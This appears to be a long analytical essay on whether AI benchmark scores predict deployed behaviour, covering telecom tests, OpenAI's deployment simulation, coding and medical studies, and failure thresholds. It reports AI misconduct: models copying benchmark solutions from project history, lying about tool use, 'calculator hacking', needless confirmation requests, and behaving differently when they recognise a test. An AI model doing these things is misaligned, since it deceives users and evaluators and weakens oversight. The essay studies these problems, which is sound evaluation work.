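None of the eight models in the TeleCom-Bench study is ZTE's, so their scores are unlikely to come from ZTE training a model on its own manuals. If ZTE later tests its own model, readers will need to know which documents and questions ZTE trained it on.

An agent can also look up an answer during the test. The software packages for SWE-Bench Pro included each project's full history, where an agent could find the finished fix. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that two Claude models sometimes did this, though most models did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the test after finding that some models had copied solutions this way. When Epoch AI runs the older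 SWE-bench Verified, it blocks internet access and deletes any history from after the original issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

A company's internal tools are harder to close off. Meta's agents can search the history of code changes, and Jha and colleagues say they can't block this without breaking the agents' normal work. They remove requests that cite the finished change, but an agent might still find that change by searching for the name of the file.

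An agent on a telecom network might similarly find the closed ticket for the fault it is supposed to diagnose. Past tickets about other faults are a legitimate source, and engineers use them. A designer could show the agent the ticket system as it was when the alarm began, then check the agent's trace for access to later records.

### When a right answer becomes wrong

A test can become outdated even if it stays secret. If ZTE releases software that clears IQ fragments automatically, the standard repair for the "super cell" alarm could become unnecessary. A new version could also rename the repair command, or a new procedure could require engineers to call someone before using it.

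Outdated keys penalize models that follow the current procedure. If 5% of the valid keys become wrong each year, about 14% are wrong after three years. A model that gives the currently correct answer 90% of the time would then score about 77%. A model that answers from the old manual could score higher despite being worse at the job.

Designers can reduce this problem by recording the software version and date with each item and including the version in the question, as TeleQnA does with 3GPP releases. A question still loses its value once no operator uses that version. Questions about past measurements, such as the sensor readings in BTS-AgentBench, barely go out of date.

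### Frozen and rolling sets

A frozen set keeps the same items, so researchers can compare models tested years apart. It can also make old results easier to correct. Kim and Lee save each agent's messages and tool calls. If they find a mistake in the scoring program, they can rescore these records without running the model, which may no longer be available.

A rolling set replaces its items regularly. Jha and colleagues had little choice but to use one, because Meta's archived tools expire after 30 to 365 days and some of the indexes its build system needs expire within days or weeks. Old changes also become harder to undo, so a frozen version of Harvest would gradually lose tasks. Rebuilding the set keeps it close to current work and lets it include tasks newer than the models' training data.

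Scores from different editions of a rolling set may not be comparable. Suppose model A scores 58% on a spring edition and model B scores 62% on an autumn edition. Model B may be better, or the autumn tasks may be easier. If model A scores 66% on the autumn edition, model B's higher score was not an improvement. A company with a rolling set therefore needs to run at least one older model on each new edition, or keep some items from one edition to the next. It could also keep each edition unchanged for as long as that edition's tools still work.

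### When the vendor builds the test

The TeleCom-Bench paper has thirteen authors, all of whom work at ZTE. The company supplied the product manuals, ran the agents that produced the traces, edited the answer keys and chose the scoring rules. It also sells equipment that such agents would manage. Low scores for general models support the case for specialized telecom systems, and Xiao and colleagues recommend more telecom-specific training.

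Exact-match scoring could favor ZTE's own agents, whose runs supplied the workflow keys, and readers can't rule this out without seeing the items. This doesn't show that ZTE biased the results, and the paper does not rank a ZTE model first.

Outsiders often lack the data to build these tests. GSMA describes telecom data as "often proprietary, fragmented, and highly technical", and Liu and colleagues say that even a single company would struggle to supply enough for a reliable test. Researchers can use substitutes, such as public chats in place of private ones or a laboratory network in place of a commercial one. But the network that Feng and colleagues built can't reproduce the problems of a city, because it has one base station and its weak-signal zone starts only six metres away.

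The reply is a good reason for vendors to supply records, but not for them to also select the items, decide which answers are correct and control the results. Operators also hold records from their own networks and could contribute them or check a vendor's answers.

Several companies can pool their material so that none of them controls the test alone. OpsEval has 11 contributors, including the rivals Huawei and ZTE, and each sent at least two experts. But only 1,392 of its questions, about 15%, come from company materials. The rest, including all 3,777 questions on 5G, come from textbooks and certification exams. Getting competitors to cooperate was evidently easier than getting many of their operational records.

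Several operators back the GSMA's telecom tests, and its *Open Telco AI* offers datasets from across the industry, including network telemetry. Vendors also take part. Huawei was among the supporters at the tests' launch, and most of the team behind TeleLogs, now part of the suite, work at Huawei. With several operators involved, someone is more likely to notice if a test favors one vendor's equipment, provided the operators can see the test items and where they came from.

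An outside audit could work even if the records have to stay private. Engineers with no stake in the result could visit the vendor, sign a confidentiality agreement and check a random sample of answer keys. If they found no wrong keys among 300, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the keys were wrong. They would also need to see the records the vendor left out, because a sample of finished items can't show which faults are missing.

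## Whether scores predict behaviour in deployment

Scores have predictive validity if they forecast how a model will behave in use. An audit can confirm that an evaluation set's answer keys are right, but it can't show that the scores have predictive validity. To test that, researchers have to make a forecast from the scores before release and compare it with what the model does once people are using it. Fixing the forecast in advance prevents them from later choosing whichever score fits best. They also need a baseline, because some forecasts are easy to get nearly right.

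Suppose engineers reject 10% of the repair plans that an operator's current model writes. The operator replays old fault tickets with a new model and predicts that engineers will reject 8% of its plans. After deployment, they reject 9.5%. The forecast was off by 1.5 percentage points, while a guess of no change would have been off by 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues do not report a comparison of this kind for TeleCom-Bench. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents by how well their rank on one set of tasks predicts their rank on others, but so far they have only designed a pilot. The available evidence comes from chat, coding and medicine:

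- Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real conversations with new OpenAI models.
- Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed developers who suddenly lost access to a high-scoring model.
- Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized study of people using models for medical advice.
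- Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared exam answers with decisions in patient records.

| Study | Source of the test items | What the researchers compared the results with |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Users' conversations with an earlier model | Users' conversations with the new model |
| Hua | Solved issues from software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | Developers' own code changes |
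| Bean and colleagues | Licensing exam questions and simulated patients | Volunteers using a model on written scenarios |
| Alaa and colleagues | Licensing exam questions | Decisions in real patients' notes |

Only the OpenAI study tests an evaluation set built from the operational records of the service it makes forecasts about. The other three test benchmarks in general. SWE-Bench Pro comes from real software work, but not that of the developers Hua followed.

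### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each reply for known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same judge on the new model's real conversations.

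The method takes only the prefix from the record and discards the old model's reply, so the old model's habits don't become the answer key the way an agent's habits can in TeleCom-Bench. But the forecast predicts what the judge will report. If the judge misses a certain kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate but be wrong about how often the model lies.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the results apply only to the remaining traffic. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, none of which measures how well a model performs its tasks. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other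 nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

They compared the simulation with two baselines. One is a no-change forecast, which assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The other uses OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers only nine of the categories.

### How close the forecasts came

The results for GPT-5.4 include some close forecasts and some large misses. These are rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories:

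| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, where the rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had run a search. This was about 21 times as common as the simulation predicted, and the no-change forecast was much closer.

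Across three releases, the simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories that the hard prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts for seven (54%). However, three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the hard prompts got seven. When small changes are included, the simulation got 20 out of 27 right and the hard prompts got 16. Developers can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more, so they can't tell which forecasts are more reliable.

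Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the broad order right will correlate well. On the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

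Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the team had chosen a stricter measure. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the judge finds it in a share *q* of real replies, the penalty is

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

The simulation had the lower (better) penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast. The study therefore does not support the team's first hypothesis, that simulation beats assuming no change (*p* = 0.66). The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

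This measure gives most weight to common behaviours. If a forecast is half the true rate, the extra penalty is about twenty times as large for a behaviour with 200 cases per 100,000 replies as for one with 10. Three categories therefore dominate the average. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, while the no-change forecast did better on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Even without calculator hacking, the no-change forecast would still have done slightly better on average.

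The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors that had made the baselines look worse than they were. The table gives the one-sided *p*-value at each stage. A low value means the simulation's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

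| Version | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were complete before release, and they did not clearly beat either baseline. The final lead over the hard prompts is encouraging, but the team says it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

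### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Let *r*(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and *r*(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

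*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first bracket contains the effect of changed traffic, because only the source of the prefixes differs. The second contains the effect of an unfaithful environment, because the model and the traffic are the same. The two effects can cancel out and make the forecast right by luck, for example if changed traffic halves an estimate and the environment doubles it.

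The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main problem was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's production system, and says it has since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will ask.

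Traffic still matters, because in many categories a single model's rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that recent conversations make better prefixes than a sample spread over several months.

The audit for new misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later audited a simulated release of that model, they found the behaviour. Simulation still badly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of what the audit would catch, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

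OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with new models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy. To test the simulated environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer who wants a track record of forecasts has to keep each version of the method running until the outcomes are known.

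### Models that recognize tests

A test also predicts poorly if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests. It mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, and many of these were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

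The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. SWE-bench was among the tests it recognized, even though its tasks come from real bug reports. Real source material is therefore not enough to make a test look like real use, because the designer's instructions and output format can reveal that it is a test. The "super cell" item, with its long list of tools and required plan format, might be just as easy to recognize.

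A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. Reasoning about oversight in general appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those test runs. An automated monitor also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

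A model's ability to recognise a test is a serious problem for tests of honesty or restraint, since the model can behave well when it believes someone is checking and badly otherwise. It is probably a smaller problem for tests of fault diagnosis, because knowing that a fault is part of a test does not reveal its cause. The model could still deliberately do badly, or take more care than it would in deployment.

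Results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how far two kinds of test can differ. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different behaviour. But a company that saw only the first result might expect misbehaviour to disappear, while the second suggests it would become less common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Astra so aware of being tested that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

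### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, network services and the results of hundreds of earlier tool calls. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second model write the tool results instead. GPT-5.5 continued about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual output.

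The team then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the simulation passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This approach is more flexible than the saved tool results in Cloud-OpsBench, but the simulator can invent a result, and a judge from the same model may not detect it.

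A realistic simulation can still give an inaccurate forecast. The team first replayed GPT-5.4's own runs and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, but did not compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what that model later did inside OpenAI. A telecom version of the simulation would also be harder to build, because a program can run copied code in isolation, but a copy of a base station's settings does not show how the station and its neighbours will react to a command.

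### Public conversations as a substitute

Few outsiders have access to a company's conversations. To see how much that matters, Williams and colleagues repeated their chat study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had let researchers publish their anonymized chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

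Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the judge worked without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

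WildChat is useful for getting a rough idea of which problems are common, but not for choosing between two similar models. It may work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its conversations come from ChatGPT users. The study has no comparable public collection for telecom faults, and the team says public substitutes for agents' work would need their own validation.

### A natural experiment on coding models

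Benchmark scores are supposed to help people choose a model that will do more for them. A researcher could test this by taking a high-scoring model away from some people and seeing what changes. Something close to that happened on June 12, 2026, when a US export control directive ended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Access returned on July 1.

Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2%, or 10.8 points less. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, measuring the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days.

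The analysis adjusts for each developer's usual merge rate and for changes that affected everyone on a given day. If *β*₁ is the remaining difference between the first period with Fable 5 and the suspension, and *β*₃ is the same difference for the period after access returned, the estimated effect is

(*β*₁ + *β*₃) / 2.

The difference was 1.4 percentage points in favour of Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua concludes that the benchmark gain did not lead to more finished work.

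The outcome is too weak to support such a firm conclusion. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 7.3 points. If Fable 5 had halved the share not merged within a week, the rate would have risen by about 3.7 points, which is within the interval.

Merging is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from opening a request to merging it was under half an hour. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, not that a colleague had checked the code or that it worked well later.

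Developers also used Fable 5 for only some of their work when it was available. They named it in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days but only 27% after it became available again. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The study also depends on pull requests whose descriptions name the model, and only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude's coding tool name it.

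Hua found no benefit on several outcomes with more room to improve. The share of requests merged within an hour started at around 75% and changed by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). A separate analysis covered five upgrades in which 1,208 developers moved to newer Claude models. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more requests a week than those who did not, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. The share of requests that failed an automated check hardly changed. These results are better evidence for the conclusion than the main result is, though developers chose when to upgrade, and none of the outcomes measures time saved.

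Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. If so, the higher score could reflect a real improvement on hard problems that have a low probability in the operational profile of developers' work. The data are consistent with this, since developers' requests did not become noticeably longer or more ambitious after upgrades, but the study has no direct measure of difficulty. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro make it even harder to know what the 10.8 points represent.

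### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues, including Payne, tested whether models help people without medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

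The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, most of whom used a search engine or trusted websites. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

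The conversations help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people left important symptoms out of their first message. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often did not include it in their answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

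Bean and colleagues then checked whether standard tests would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with the results for real users. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

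Simulated patients were little better at predicting real results. The team had a language model play each participant, and these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. If the simulation had predicted real results perfectly, a scenario one point easier for simulated users would also have been one point easier for real ones, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but they give reason for caution about sets such as BTS-AgentBench, CXBENCH and KlinikeBench, which all rely on simulated users.

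The study also differed from deployment, since the participants were not ill and worked from written descriptions. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. They added the comparisons with MedQA and simulated patients after registering their plan.

### Exam answers and patient records

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with real cases from a large academic hospital. For each question, they took the correct drug or diagnosis and found ten doctors' notes in which it appeared in the plan for the patient. They then tested whether models could reach the same decision from the rest of the note. Their main measure is

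*α* = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

They found that *α* was only a little higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases, and concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. But the overall figure already includes the cases whose exam questions the model got right. A better comparison is with the cases whose questions it got wrong. If both published figures cover the same cases, the accuracy on that group, *b*, follows from

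overall accuracy = *m* × *α* + (1 − *m*) × *b*,

where *m* is the model's MedQA score. The last column below comes from this calculation, so it is approximate.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam answer right (*α*) | Real cases, exam answer wrong (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
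| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Four of the seven models were at least twice as accurate on cases matching exam questions they had answered correctly as on cases matching questions they had answered incorrectly. For GPT-4, accuracy was almost the same in both groups. The exam therefore seems to provide some information about which subjects a given model knows.

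Exam scores were no help in choosing between models for real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation between scores on the exam and on real cases, but the seven pairs in the table give a correlation of about −0.06. With so few models, the true value could be strongly positive or negative. GPT-4 scored 17 points higher than Llama 3 on the exam and 20 points lower on real cases. Part of this difference comes from how often GPT-4 gave no answer to the real notes, which may be due more to caution than to a lack of knowledge. The exam also supplies a list of options, unlike the notes.

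These models are old, and exam scores have since risen. In *From Small to Large* (2026), recent models scored between 67.5% and 94.7% on MedQA, all above the human passing mark of 60%. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* found little difference between the strongest models on Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to health specialties. When nearly all the best models pass an exam with high marks, their scores can't help much in predicting which of them will do best in a clinic.

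Models still do much better on exam knowledge than on clinical cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on medical guidelines but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about a patient (0.770 on average) but poor at matching them to evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160).

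The laboratory scenarios are still a test, with criteria that physicians wrote, and nobody studied the models in deployment. But the models ranked differently from one level to another. A hospital that relied on guideline scores, where the best and worst models differ by only 0.022, could easily choose one of the weaker models for interpreting its patients' results.

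## What a score can show about readiness for safety-relevant work

A system is ready for deployment when it is good and safe enough for a stated job under stated conditions. Even with an accurate forecast of how often it will fail, an operator has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, given the harm the failures could do. An operator who knows only that the system scored 95% on a set of test items has to establish several other things before calling it ready.

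| What the operator has to establish | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The items cover the job | A comparison of the set with the operator's own faults, including rare ones |
| The scoring is right | Experts' checks of the answer keys and of samples of accepted and rejected answers |
| The score applies to the whole system | Tests of the model with its instructions, tools, permissions and human supervisors |
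| The likely mistakes are tolerable | A count of failures at each level of severity |
| Failures are rare enough | A limit set in advance, and enough independent trials to show that the system meets it |

Strong evidence in one row does not make up for a gap in another. Ten thousand more items won't help if the answer keys are wrong or if the set has no faults from planned maintenance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets similar conditions for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. There must be enough trials, the test inputs must represent real use, and good results must extend to prompts outside the test.

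Published scores often come from a different system than the one an operator would run. In TeleCom-Bench, for example, each model answered three times and the majority answer counted. If a model is right 80% of the time on every item, the majority of three answers will be right about 90% of the time. An operator's agent using that model would still fail on one fault in five if it planned each repair only once.

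### The 95% threshold for autonomous use

Xiao and colleagues compare the repair plans in TeleCom-Bench with a 95% threshold they describe as "required for autonomous deployment in production networks". They cite no source for this figure and do not explain how they arrived at it.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into a number of failures by multiplying it by the number of requests. At 1,000 faults a day, a system that is right 95% of the time takes 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 wrong actions a day. All 50 could be harmless commands that leave the alarms for an engineer to clear, or they could include a reset that shuts down a working base station and cuts off emergency calls.

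An operator can derive a threshold by starting from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Let *L* be the number of outages it will accept in a period, *N* the number of faults in that period, and *s* the share of wrong actions that cause an outage. The system then has to be right at least this often:

1 − *L* / (*N* × *s*)

Suppose the operator has 30,000 faults a month and accepts one outage in that time. If one wrong action in 20 causes an outage, the agent has to be right 99.93% of the time. If other software blocks the most dangerous commands, so that only one wrong action in 2,000 causes an outage, 93.3% is enough. The accuracy required for the same tolerance for harm can therefore be above or below 95%, depending on what the agent has permission to do.

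Aviation requirements also start from consequences. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many such systems.

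A very strict threshold can also be a mistake if it rules out a system that is better than the present arrangement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. If a network's engineers choose the wrong repair for 8% of faults, an agent that chooses wrongly for 5% may be an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more harmful than theirs. TeleCom-Bench has no results from engineers that would allow this comparison.

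The threshold also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* compares three definitions, ranging from one that covers only harmful output to one that also includes gibberish. For a repair plan, the strictest definition would count any departure from the answer key as a failure, and the most lenient would count only plans that cause harm. Exact match uses the strictest definition, so a score of 95% would not necessarily mean 50 wrong actions a day.

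A score of exactly 95% would not show that a model's true accuracy is above 95%, because scores vary by chance. On the 446 repair items in TeleCom-Bench's detailed results, a model would need about 432 correct answers, or 97%, for the operator to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 95%. This calculation assumes that the items are independent and representative of the operator's faults.

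### How severity can change a ranking

Consider two models that each handle the same 1,000 faults. Model A makes 30 mistakes and model B makes 50, so A has the higher score. But they make different kinds of mistake:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 970 | 950 |
| Mistakes that delay a repair | 20 | 49 |
| Mistakes that cause an outage | 10 | 1 |
| Total harm if an outage is 100 times as bad as a delay | 1,020 | 149 |

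The choice of 100 is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If an outage is *w* times as bad as a delay, A does more harm when 20 + 10*w* > 49 + *w*, or when *w* is above about 3.2. Most operators could agree that an outage is more than four times as bad as a delay, even if they couldn't agree on an exact figure.

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, found a similar reversal in a test on power grids. The agent searches a standard model grid with 46 lines and other branches for the pairs whose loss would do the most damage to the rest of the grid. It can run a full check on only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and then reports up to 20.

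One measure is the share of the 20 worst pairs that the agent reports after checking them. Another is the gap in severity between the worst pair on the grid and the worst pair that the agent checked. Mylonas and colleagues compared language models with simple programs that choose pairs by fixed rules:

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported | Severity gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 0.691 |
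| Program that combines three rankings | 22.5% | 0 |
| Program that ranks pairs by their normal load | 51.9% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 reported more of the worst pairs than the program with three rankings, but it sometimes missed the single worst pair, which that program always found. An operator mainly worried about the worst case would prefer that program to GPT-5.5. The simplest program did best on both measures.

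The reversal is weak evidence about GPT-5.5 itself. The test used eight variants of one grid, and GPT-5.5's share varied so much between them that its 7.5-point lead has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The severity measure also leaves out voltage problems, which matter on a real grid.

Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's checked report. A second version weights each missing case by its severity:

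severity of the missing dangerous cases / severity of all dangerous cases

The false-safe rate is a useful measure because an agent that overlooks a danger may leave an operator worse off than one that reports it is unsure. But the rate needs careful design. In the pilot, 52 pairs count as dangerous and an agent can report only 20, so even a perfect report would have a false-safe rate of 62%.

Severity weights depend partly on judgment, and a single weighted total can hide them. An operator can publish the number of failures at each severity level so that others can apply their own weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which surveys 373 studies, similarly recommends reporting a model's capability, its robustness and its developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

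### How much a clean test shows

Dangerous mistakes may be so rare that a test contains none. If a model makes such mistakes at a rate *p*, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur traces this rule to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true rate may be much lower.

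| Trials without a dangerous mistake | 95% upper bound on the rate | Mistakes this allows at 1,000 faults a day |
|---|---|---|
| 223 | 1.3% | 13 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |

The detailed TeleCom-Bench results cover 223 repair items in each language, so a model could complete one set without a dangerous mistake and still make 13 a day in use. To show that the rate of dangerous mistakes is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 trials without one. If one occurred, the operator would need about 47,000 trials.

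Kaur also calculates how well a clean result can distinguish between two possible failure rates. With 520 items, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. At rates ten times lower, 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely from the model with the lower rate. The test therefore gives almost no evidence about rare failures, even though it can give good evidence about common ones.

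All these figures assume independent trials. Similar faults from one site are not independent, because they may share a vendor, software version and set of procedures. If the model can produce the right command for that version, it may get every item right, and 1,000 more items of the same kind would show little about how it would perform at a site with a different version.

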